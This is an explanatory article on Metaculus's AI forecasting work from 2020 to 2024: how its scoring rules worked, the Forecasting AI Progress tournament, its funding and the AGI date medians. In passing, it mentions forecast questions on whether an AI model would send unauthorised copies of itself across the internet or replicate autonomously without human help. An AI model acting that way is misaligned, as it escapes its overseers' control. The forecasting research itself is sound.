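# Metaculus's AI forecasting questions and tournaments under Gaia Dempsey, 2020 to 2024

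## Metaculus from 2020 to 2024: how it worked, who led it and who paid

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where thousands of people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. Gaia Dempsey was its chief executive from 2020 to April 2024. The site covered artificial intelligence among many other subjects, including pandemics, geopolitics and the climate. In 2020 and 2021 Metaculus held a $50,000 tournament on AI progress, and two of its questions on when general AI (roughly, a single system able to do many kinds of task) would arrive were widely quoted.

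Metaculus collects probabilities directly from forecasters, who stake no money. On a prediction market, by contrast, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up, enter a probability and explain it in the comments.

### From a draft to an answer

Some Metaculus questions were binary, meaning they had a yes or no answer, such as a 2021 question on whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November of that year. Metaculus staff wrote many such questions, but any logged-in user could propose one, and moderators chose among the proposals and edited them. Most of the work went into the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how and when a question resolves. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract in its general FAQ. Two people who read them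 carefully should expect the same events to count. The background text on the same page is not binding.

Forecasters then used a slider to enter their probability, and could change it until the question closed. The site hid the crowd's forecast for a while after the question opened so that the first few forecasts would not influence later ones. Unemployment fell below 5% before the deadline, and the question resolved No.

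Each forecaster's score was an average over the planned life of the question, with each forecast weighted by how long it stood. If the question resolved early, the remaining days counted as zero. This reduced the score of someone who had been right from the start, but it closed a loophole. A question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes on any day but can resolve No only at the end. Without the zeros, a forecaster could enter nearly 100% at first and drop to a low number later. They would score well if a landing came early, and if none came, the bad early forecast would be only a small part of a long average.

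Until April 2023, Metaculus used the label Ambiguous for every question that could not be given an answer. It then kept that label for cases where nobody could establish what had happened, and introduced Annulled for cases where the facts were clear but the question's wording or assumptions were flawed. Metaculus does not score either kind. Questions that rest on an AI benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, can fail in both ways, because the people who run the benchmark may stop publishing results or change how they measure.

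Many of the AI questions had a date or a number as the answer instead of yes or no. On these continuous questions, forecasters build a probability distribution from up to five bell-shaped curves with adjustable weights. The range can be open at either end, which lets forecasters assign some probability outside it. For instance, a question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved only as "later than 29 March 2022", the upper end of its range.

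### The two aggregates

The Community Prediction, Metaculus' public aggregate, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In Metaculus' own example, two forecasters at 80% and 60% produce a Community Prediction of 70%. When a third forecasts 20%, it falls to 60%, whereas a plain average would fall to 53%. The median thus changes as opinion changes, but a single outlier has a limited effect on it.

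The headline figure on a date question is the median of the crowd's distribution. A median of 2040 means the crowd thought the event was as likely to happen before 2040 as to happen later or not within the question's range. The crowd can still have put a lot of probability on dates as far apart as 2030 and 2070, which is easy to forget when someone quotes only the median.

The second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, weighted forecasters by their past performance. It then "extremised" the result, moving it further from 50% (raising a 70% forecast, for example) to correct for what Metaculus staff called systematic cognitive biases. Across the site as a whole, it was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 (lower is better). Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, after Dempsey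 had left.

### Brier score, CRPS and log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and random probabilities average about 0.33.

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are as well as how good the forecaster is. A forecaster who says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time can't do better without more information, but their average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, not far from the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. If they say 95% about events that happen 95% of the time, their average is about 0.05. Comparing Brier scores between AI questions and, say, election questions therefore mixes up skill with difficulty.

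For dates and numbers, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. First rescale the question's range so that it runs from 0 to 1. Write F(x) for the probability the forecaster gave to an answer at or below x, and y for the true answer. Then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where the bracketed term is 1 once x has reached the true answer and 0 before that. In words: cut the range at every possible point, treat "is the answer at or below this point?" as a binary question each time, and average the Brier scores.

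A flat forecast, which spreads its probability evenly, has F(x) = x. If the true answer is 0.5, the gap is x up to the midpoint and 1 − x after it, and the integral comes to 0.083. If the true answer is 0, the integral comes to 0.333. Lower is better here too, so the flat forecast scores best when the answer is in the middle and worst when it is at the edges. A forecast that puts all its probability on one value scores the distance between that value and the answer. If the value is 0.4 and the answer is 0.5, the score is 0.1, slightly worse than the flat forecast's 0.083.

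The log score depends only on how much probability the forecast put on the true answer. The April 2024 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it with the natural logarithm. On a range closed at both ends, the flat forecast has a density of 1 everywhere, so it scores ln 1 = 0. A forecast with twice the flat density on the true answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one with half the flat density scores about −0.69. Higher log scores are better, whereas lower is better for the other two scores. Two older Metaculus measures used logarithms to base 2, so doubling the flat density adds exactly 1 to the score. The base doesn't affect a score's sign, but the sizes of scores in different bases are not comparable.

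CRPS and the log score can differ sharply for the same forecast. A forecaster who puts all their probability in a narrow band just short of the true answer gets a good CRPS, because the probability is on the correct side of nearly every threshold. The same forecast gets a very poor log score, because its density at the answer itself is almost zero. Metaculus adds a flat layer of 0.01 to every distribution, which keeps the log score from falling below about −4.6. Even so, the log score penalizes overconfidence much more than CRPS does, which will matter for AI questions in particular.

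Users' profiles showed a different measure, called points, which Metaculus used to rank people until late 2023. Points combined a score against a fixed 50% baseline with a bet against the other forecasters, weighted by how many people had forecast on the question. With 30 forecasters, the multiplier was 60 for the baseline part and 30 for the bet. With 210, it was 90 for each, so disagreeing with the crowd and being right counted for relatively more on busy questions. Metaculus then replaced points with a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's.

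All of these scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters score best on average by entering the probability they actually believe. On the Baseline score, a person who believes 80% can expect +28 by entering 80%, +21 by entering 90%, and −34 by entering 99%.

### Dempsey's years in charge

Dempsey came to Metaculus from technology companies. The Org's career profile *Gaia Dempsey* lists her as a co-founder of DAQRI, an augmented-reality firm, and the founder of 7th Future, a consultancy on the ethical use of new technologies. When Metaculus named her chief executive, it said she had already spent more than a year there, first as an adviser and then as the main force behind its pandemic project.

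That notice is undated. The Org gives June 2020. Profile sites like it are often weak evidence, but summer 2020 fits the other signs. The exact month she took over matters somewhat for who deserves credit for the AI questions. The first of the two questions on general AI opened in January 2020, before she took over, and the second opened in August 2020, at about the time she did.

Metaculus announced Deger Turan as Dempsey's successor on 18 April 2024. Turan had been president of the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed a tool to improve communication between governments and under-resourced communities, according to *Vehbi Deger Turan*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science-policy organisation.

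### The money

Most of the known grants came through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In July 2019, about a year before Dempsey became chief executive, Open Philanthropy agreed a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for an AI forecasting tournament, to support work on "forecasting the future of machine learning". This was the earliest of the grants and the only one in the period specifically for AI.

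Metaculus received a $5.5 million grant in May 2022 to improve its platform as a whole and the services it sold or offered around it. The reasons given in Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) include the hope of better planning tools for areas "such as mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". Dempsey announced the award that July in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good* (2022).

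Metaculus received a further $3 million in April 2023, again for the platform. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* (2023) gives the reason as more accurate forecasts in fields that Open Philanthropy cared about, such as AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) gives the same reason for a grant of $2.75 million in April 2024. That grant arrived in the month of the handover, so Turan presumably oversaw most of the spending.

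Metaculus also received smaller grants from other funders. According to a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, it had received over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds as of August 2022, through a grant round that ran from May to August 2021. The entry does not connect the money with AI. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $20,000 in October 2022, the month before the exchange went bankrupt.

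The three platform grants add up to $11.25 million, more than a hundred times the AI contract. It would be a mistake to read all of that as money for AI forecasting, because the same software and staff served questions on every other subject. It would also be a mistake to count only the $100,000, given that Open Philanthropy named AI each time it paid for the platform. The grants simply do not allow a figure for what the AI forecasts cost. (Open Philanthropy also gave $532,400, under *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments*, for contests between people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots; the tournaments for AI forecasting bots began in July 2024, after Dempsey had left.)

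### What Dempsey said the forecasts were for

In September 2022, four months after the largest grant, Dempsey published her clearest statement of her plans for AI. Metaculus had just passed a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions. She also announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with public aims in its charter. The charter committed Metaculus to supporting people who study and practise forecasting, informing the decisions of those who serve the public good, and widening public access to forecasts. The company was to report on these commitments every year.

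She named four areas of focus: biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI. She argued that AI promised "both enormous risks and opportunities for society", and that forecasts could help people navigate its arrival. Metaculus would therefore build a team solely for AI forecasting. Lawrence Phillips, until then its senior machine learning engineer, became AI Forecasting Lead, with three posts to fill at once and a roadmap to write. Metaculus filled at least one of those posts, since Will Aldred later signed an analysis of its AI track record under the title AI Forecasting Research Analyst.

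In the post, Dempsey did not name a law, a budget or a laboratory's decision that a forecast about AI should change. She was more concrete in FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, an interview about climate policy in which AI forecasts did not come up. There she compared forecasting to the scientific method, in which scientists trust a theory when it correctly predicts what happens next. She said Metaculus applies that test to public policy and gives weight to analysts based on their accuracy rather than their job titles.

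Some of these points apply to AI questions better than others. Dempsey stressed the rigorous feedback that forecasters get from their scores, but they may wait decades for feedback on a question about the 2040s. She also said that the aggregation gave more weight to people with a good record. That was true of the Metaculus Prediction, but the Community Prediction weighted people by how recently they had forecast, regardless of their record. She described the forecasts as statistically independent, with errors that cancel out. They are only partly independent, because forecasters on Metaculus read one another's comments and can see the Community Prediction after the opening blackout. She also left out a condition given in Metaculus's general FAQ, that errors balance only if the whole group does not lean the same way.

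Her most practical proposal was the conditional forecast. Metaculus would collect one forecast assuming a government adopts a policy and another assuming it does not, and officials would use the difference to judge what the policy was worth. That difference can be misleading. A government that subsidises car chargers probably has voters who were already keen on electric cars, and forecasters who know this will predict more electric cars under the subsidy even if they think it has no effect.

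## The Forecasting AI Progress tournament and the later question series

Metaculus opened its Forecasting AI Progress tournament on 14 December 2020, about six months after Dempsey became chief executive. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had commissioned the forecasts in 2019. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes a plan to collect a very large set of AI forecasts over different time spans, use them to train models that combine forecasts well, and publish the results. The advisory board included Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

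### Three rounds and $50,000 in prizes

The tournament had three rounds, named after machine learning terms, with about 30 questions each. In the Maximum Likelihood round, people forecast where AI benchmarks and other indicators would stand about six months after the round opened. The Hill Climbing round opened in January 2021 with a horizon of about 12 months, and the Deep Learning round opened in February with a horizon of about 24 months. Forecasters had two months to enter and revise their forecasts in each round. After April 2021 they could no longer change their Deep Learning forecasts, most of which were for February 2023.

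Some questions had much longer horizons. Metaculus' *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021), for example, is about the fastest machine in June 2030. When it closed in March 2025, the median forecast was 49.9 exaFLOPS, or about 50 billion billion calculations a second. Entrants had to answer these long questions, but their forecasts did not count towards the prizes, because Metaculus wanted to pay the winners before the answers were known. The organisers suggested in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, which announced this rule, that the long questions might be the most important ones for understanding the future of AI. But entrants who only wanted the money could guess carelessly on them without hurting their chances of a prize.

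The exact cut-off is not entirely clear. In a post for the first round, Metaculus told entrants that questions resolving after about mid-February 2022 would not count, which seems inconsistent with a paid 24-month round. The tournament page gives an end date of May 2023, so Metaculus probably waited for the later questions to resolve.

Forecasting prizes came to $43,500: $7,000 for the Maximum Likelihood round, $9,000 for Hill Climbing, $7,500 for Deep Learning, and $20,000 for the Bayes Prize, which went to the best forecasters over all three rounds. The top five forecasters shared each prize. The other $6,500 was for essays. Someone who came first in every round and overall would have won $15,200.

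To win anything in a round, a forecaster had to answer every question in it. For the two later rounds, Metaculus also required at least three comments. The first rule stopped people from winning by answering only the questions they knew well, but it also left fewer people eligible to win. The Hill Climbing leaderboard in Metaculus' *Contests* lists 94 people, of whom only 20 answered all 24 questions. On the Deep Learning leaderboard, 25 of 76 people answered every question.

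The tournament used Metaculus's usual time-averaged points, which rewarded forecasting early and then updating. The points for beating other forecasters made hard questions worth the effort, since a forecaster could be very inaccurate and still gain if everyone else was less accurate.

Paying only the top five probably weakened the incentive to report honest probabilities. Metaculus's scores reward honest probabilities on average, but a forecaster in tenth place wins no money and may have a better chance of a prize by gambling. Gambles or mistakes could lose many points. The top Hill Climbing forecaster had 714 points and the last had −2,666.

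### The parallel contest on Hypermind

Entrants could not also forecast the questions on Hypermind, a forecasting company based in France and the United States. Open Philanthropy contracted to pay Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament and Metaculus $100,000. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021) dates the Hypermind award to March 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021) lists a second contract that month, of $147,180, to support other forecasts on AI.

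Hypermind's contest ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021, with 26 questions and about $7,000 in prizes, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. Its forecasts concerned 2023 and 2030, so it probably overlapped most with the Deep Learning round. Explaining the contest's purpose in ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, Hypermind's co-founder Emile Servan-Schreiber said that sceptics who say AI will never manage some task always turn out wrong, while enthusiasts are usually far too optimistic about when it will happen. He hoped a crowd would do better than either.

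### The questions and their answers

The tournament's questions covered AI benchmarks, compute, the number of new research papers and economic indicators. Each forecast below is the median of the Metaculus Prediction when the question closed.

| Kind | What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Best score on SuperGLUE (language understanding), June 2021 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
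| Benchmark | Best score on COCO (finding objects in images), January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Benchmark | Best accuracy on miniImageNet (recognising images from one example), February 2023 | 89.9% | 86.1% |
| Compute | Combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers, June 2021 | 3.17 exaFLOPS | 2.80 exaFLOPS |
| Compute | Largest AI training run so far, February 2023 | 57,278 petaFLOPS-days | 31,713 petaFLOPS-days |
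| Compute | Graphics chip performance per dollar, January 2022 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| Papers | Preprints on few-shot learning, December 2020 to June 2021 | 746 | 744 |
| Papers | Preprints on natural language processing, January 2021 to January 2022 | 9,582 | 8,066 |
| Economy | Weight of technology and communications in the S&P 500, June 2021 | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Economy | Price of IGM, a technology share fund, February 2023, in 2019 dollars | $461 | $281 |

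The size of a forecast's error is a poor guide to its score. On an earlier COCO question, for June 2021, the middle half of the forecast lay between 57.32 and 57.61, so forecasters in effect expected the record to stand. A new paper then raised it to 58.70. The median was only about 2% too low, but the log score was −2.61 because the forecast had put almost no probability on a value that high. The forecast for the largest training run was 81% too high but still scored 0.87, because forecasters were uncertain and had spread their probability widely.

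The graphics chip forecast was wrong for reasons that had little to do with AI. Supply problems after the start of the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed prices up, so a dollar bought about a third of the performance that forecasters expected. The supercomputer forecast was too high. TOP500's *June 2021* (2021), the official ranking, showed only one new machine in the top ten in six months.

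### Prieto's analysis of 69 answers

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) checked how well the Metaculus Prediction had done. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy published the analysis, but Prieto presented the conclusions as his own and warned that nobody else had vetted them thoroughly.

To look for bias, he calculated the percentile at which each true answer fell in the forecast distribution, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasters are well calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. Over all 69 questions he found no significant departure from an even spread, but this was because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out.

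Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Results exceeded the median forecast on 20 of the 32 benchmark questions and fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution on 15, compared with about eight expected if the forecasts were well calibrated. Forecasters overestimated compute and paper counts, with results below the median forecast on 8 of 10 compute questions and 15 of 17 paper questions. Economic forecasts were also slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

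Prieto had doubts about one tempting explanation, that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and real-world impact lag behind. Supercomputers in the TOP500 mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips, so their speed is a poor measure of AI progress. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

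Many of the questions also overlapped, which is another reason for caution. Three questions with different dates were about the record on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test, and all three resolved at 90.94. The paper counts for 2021 overlapped with the counts for the two years to February 2023. There were therefore fewer than 69 separate chances to be wrong, so the differences between categories are less certain than the significance tests suggest.

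The mean log score when the questions closed was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. If both figures use base-2 logarithms, as Metaculus's older log scores did, the typical tournament forecast gave the true answer about 1.6 times the probability density of a flat distribution, and the typical forecast across the whole site gave it about 4.5 times. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance, and suggested that the questions were harder than usual or had attracted less or poorer forecasting despite the prizes.

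The gap is probably real but overstated. Tournament questions closed between four months and two years before the answer was known, while many other Metaculus questions stay open until much nearer the date, when forecasters know more. The mean also depends heavily on a few questions. Without the two on graphics chip prices, which scored −8.07 and −5.67, it would be 0.93. Also leaving out the four questions that scored above 5 would lower it to 0.60.

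About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution, which is better than it sounds because even a perfect forecaster can lose to one. When forecasting the total of two dice, for example, a perfect forecaster gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 each less than the flat distribution's one in eleven. One of those totals comes up a third of the time, so the perfect forecaster beats the flat distribution on only two rolls in three.

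Prieto found no sign that forecasts were worse when the answer was further away, but it is still quite possible that the distance mattered a lot. His 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to +0.002 points of log score per day. The longest questions closed roughly 550 days further from their answers than the shortest, so the interval allows a difference of about 1.1 points in either direction, which is more than the mean score.

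The number of forecasters made no measurable difference either. Between about 25 and 100 people answered each question, and Prieto thought even the smallest crowds were probably large enough that extra people added little.

He saw no common cause behind the biggest misses, and none looked like bad luck in the final days. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic. The result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile on 14 of the 69 questions, compared with about seven expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

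Most of the answers came in before or shortly after the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Prieto thought that period felt different from the one that followed, so the biases may not have persisted.

Prieto also looked at an earlier series, which Metaculus ran on a separate part of its site in late 2019 and early 2020, largely before Dempsey took charge. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Their mean log score on continuous questions was 1.766, much better than the tournament's 0.701, and he found no evidence of bias. The higher score doesn't establish that expertise helps, because only 11 continuous questions had resolved, and they were different questions that may have been easier. The results on the 23 binary questions were a very weak hint that the forecasters had been too cautious.

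### Benchmark questions outside the tournament

Metaculus also had benchmark questions that were not part of any contest. Barnett's *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* (2020) closed in November 2020 with a median forecast of 11 March 2021 from 37 forecasters. A model reached the human baseline on the benchmark, SuperGLUE, on 30 December 2020. The forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress, as in most of the tournament's misses, but only by ten weeks.

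Metaculus did better in a later comparison. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Progress on MATH and MMLU was far faster than those forecasters expected. He then recorded his own forecasts of these two scores for June 2023 alongside the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from July 2022. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* found that Steinhardt and Metaculus had done best and were both well calibrated, ahead of Hypermind and a separate group of AI experts and experienced generalist forecasters. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, and by July 2022 everyone had already seen progress exceed expectations once, but it suggests that the crowd's pessimism about benchmarks in early 2021 did not last.

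### The essay contest of 2022

Metaculus had promised the $6,500 for essays when the tournament began, but did not open the contest until 8 February 2022, with a deadline of 16 April. It named the award the Dreyfus Prize, after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of claims about AI. Writers had to include at least three Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus explained in *AI Progress Essay Contest* that a probability alone often does not show what is driving it or what anyone should do about it. Judges gave two thirds of the weight to quality and one third to relevance.

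Over 20 people or teams entered, and four writers won the five prizes. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* summarises the winning essays. The most useful one for judging the forecasts is by Marius Hobbhahn, who looked at whether the Metaculus crowd expected a fast "takeoff", meaning a rapid transformation of the world once very capable AI arrives. Forecasts about the economy and science in general implied a slow takeoff, while forecasts about transformative AI itself implied a fast one. Quoting only one set would therefore have misrepresented what Metaculus users believed.

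The user AABoyles checked which AI advances had surprised Metaculus forecasters since 2016. AI had mastered the game StarCraft and learned to write code sooner than they expected, and image generation was a milder surprise. They had anticipated progress in poker and protein folding. Progress on Winograd problems, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, may have been slower than they expected.

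Ege Erdil won with two essays. One used a model of accelerating growth to estimate that the world economy might be radically transformed about three months after advanced AI was widely deployed. The other used the history of economic growth to estimate that the economy had about ten doublings left before its next sharp acceleration. He argued that expecting the acceleration within about 20 years would require evidence six times as likely if it was coming as if it was not. He thought progress in AI was impressive but not evidence that strong. The fifth essay, by steven0461, covered futures with no transformative AI by 2050. Its leading explanation, at 21%, was that transformative AI would need much more compute than people expected.

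### Two question series in March 2024

Between the essay contest and 2024, Metaculus seems to have put less effort into new AI series. EA Forum's *Metaculus*, a list of announcements from mid-2023 to March 2024, includes contests on flu, space technology and alternative proteins, but its only AI series dates from March 2024. The list is incomplete, so this is weak evidence.

The first of the two 2024 series, Future of AI, was based on work by the consultancy Arb Research. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), which Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin wrote for Open Philanthropy, is a long list of questions graded by importance. Some suited a forecasting site, such as how much computing speed a dollar would buy on Nvidia's best chip in 2025. Others were important but very hard to resolve, such as the chance that the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute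 would send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. For these, the Arb team proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would settle the answer by judgement.

This did not fit well with Metaculus's preference for explicit, rigorous resolution criteria. The Arb team expected fewer of their questions to work there than on Manifold, a prediction market with looser rules. They said the 2020 tournament had "bounded success." They recommended Manifold if only one platform could be used, partly to see how well it would perform.

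Metaculus went ahead with a subset, which Will Aldred adapted. Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) gives a start date of 31 January 2024, but Metaculus announced the series on 13 March. Some of the questions had already appeared on the site. People could forecast whether governments would set up an international AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would evaluate leading models. Other questions covered the EU AI Act and the safety teams at AI companies. These questions were much closer to the decisions of governments and laboratories than the 2020 questions about benchmark scores, but the series runs until 2048, so some will take many years to resolve.

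Harvard's AI Safety Student Team wrote the questions for the second series, AI Benchmarks, drawing on work by the forecaster Eli Lifland. The series opened in mid-March 2024, a month before Dempsey's successor took over, and had no prize money. The subjects included GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, and GAIA, which measures how well AI assistants handle practical tasks with tools such as a web browser. Other questions covered whether AI agents could copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help, which researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation.

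The best GPQA score before 2025 was 87.7%, according to romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024). The Community Prediction of 87.6% on that page is the median when the question closed on 31 December 2024, by which time forecasters could look up the leading score. romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (2024) has the same problem, with a closing median of 65% and a result of 65.12%. To judge how well forecasters predicted these scores in advance, one would need the medians from the spring. The 2020 tournament avoided this problem by closing its questions months or years before the answers were known.

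## When will general AI arrive: the two date questions and how their forecasts moved

Metaculus's two most quoted AI questions ask when one system will pass four quite different tests, whereas each question in the tournament was about a single measure.

Anthony (2020) asked the first of the two date questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020, before Dempsey took over. The username probably belongs to Anthony Aguirre, the Metaculus co-founder. Surveys of AI researchers at the time gave dates from 2040 to well past 2100, and he hoped the crowd could narrow that range. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the SuperGLUE question, followed with a harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), which opened on 23 August 2020.

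| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust Winograd test | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Problem-solving | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with a single answer to each |
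| Action | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

Anthony's tests were meant to be easy for a typical college graduate, according to Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), which reproduces the question as it stood in March 2023. Barnett's tests only had to be possible for some humans. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, had a silver medal for a program that could pass as human in a typed conversation. In Barnett's version, the judges know their task is to identify the machine, and they ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans.

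Both questions also require a "unified" system, to rule out a bundle of specialised programs. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for instance, or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game.

A public demonstration is enough to resolve either question, and so is a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could pass. If people dispute a claim on the weakly general AI question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. A similar committee can resolve the general AI question by vote. For both questions, the answer is the date when someone first described the system in public, which may be well before anyone agrees that it qualifies.

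The wording of the general AI criteria must have changed after the question opened in August 2020. The criteria include APPS, which came out in 2021, and Manifold's mirror of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces them with a "circa-2021" model car. The earliest forecasters were therefore answering a somewhat different question.

### Six years of medians

The table below combines figures from Metaculus's own pages with figures that others recorded. The Decoder's spring 2023 news article, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, also covers 2020 and 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander recorded the weakly general median in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Commenters on the forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) compared earlier values, and the blog post *The end of the world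 is getting nearer* (2022) contains a running log. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gives both medians for the same day. Two of the recent figures come from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) and from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of pages it cites.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
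| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| February 2021 | 2036 | | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
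| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
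| January 2026 | | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between June and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| After 10 November 2026 | | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The Decoder reported that forecasters had moved their date for weakly general AI about 25 years earlier since early 2020. That is roughly right for the two endpoints, but the starting forecast of 2050 came from only about 20 people, and the median had already dropped to 2032 by August 2020. By spring 2023 the median was about six years earlier than that, after a long period in the 2040s.

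In February 2021, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2036, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2029 to 2059. Forecasters gave about a 10% chance that it would arrive within the next few years and another 10% chance that it was more than a century away.

Sources seem to disagree on the forecasts around March 2023. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, wrote on 24 March that weakly general AI was a little over two years away and general AI about ten, or roughly mid-2025 and 2033. The Decoder's dates from about the same time are January 2026 and October 2031. Leong was probably rounding, though the medians could also have moved within a few weeks. The general AI median had shifted quickly before. One forecaster noted it at 28 June 2036 in July 2022 and at 30 July 2043 that September, and it's hard to think of any news from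 those two months that would justify moving the forecast back seven years.

When Dempsey left in April 2024, the median date for weakly general AI was probably in or near 2026, since readings from before and after her departure both fell in that year. The median for general AI was probably around 2031, since The Decoder gave it as October 2031 in spring 2023 and Wiblin as July 2031 at the start of 2025. These estimates are rough because both medians had moved a lot in 2022.

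### The fall in April 2022

The median forecast for weakly general AI had drifted around the 2040s for about a year. In April 2022 it fell from 2042 to 2033 in around two weeks, the sharpest change since the question opened, as Alexander pointed out in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*.

Three AI developments came just before, between 29 March and 6 April. DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers had been training language models on too little data for their size. Google announced PaLM, a very large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which produced pictures from written descriptions. Alexander suggested that these developments caused the fall, which fits the timing but is still a guess.

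The number of forecasters also rose from 284 to 354 in about a month, with some 60 joining within a few days, according to comments under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. The Community Prediction gave more weight to recent predictions. Metaculus's rule of thumb was that it could change substantially once the number of new predictions reached the square root of the number of forecasters, which is about 17 for 284 forecasters. The 60 or so newcomers could therefore have moved the median a long way even if nobody else had changed their mind.

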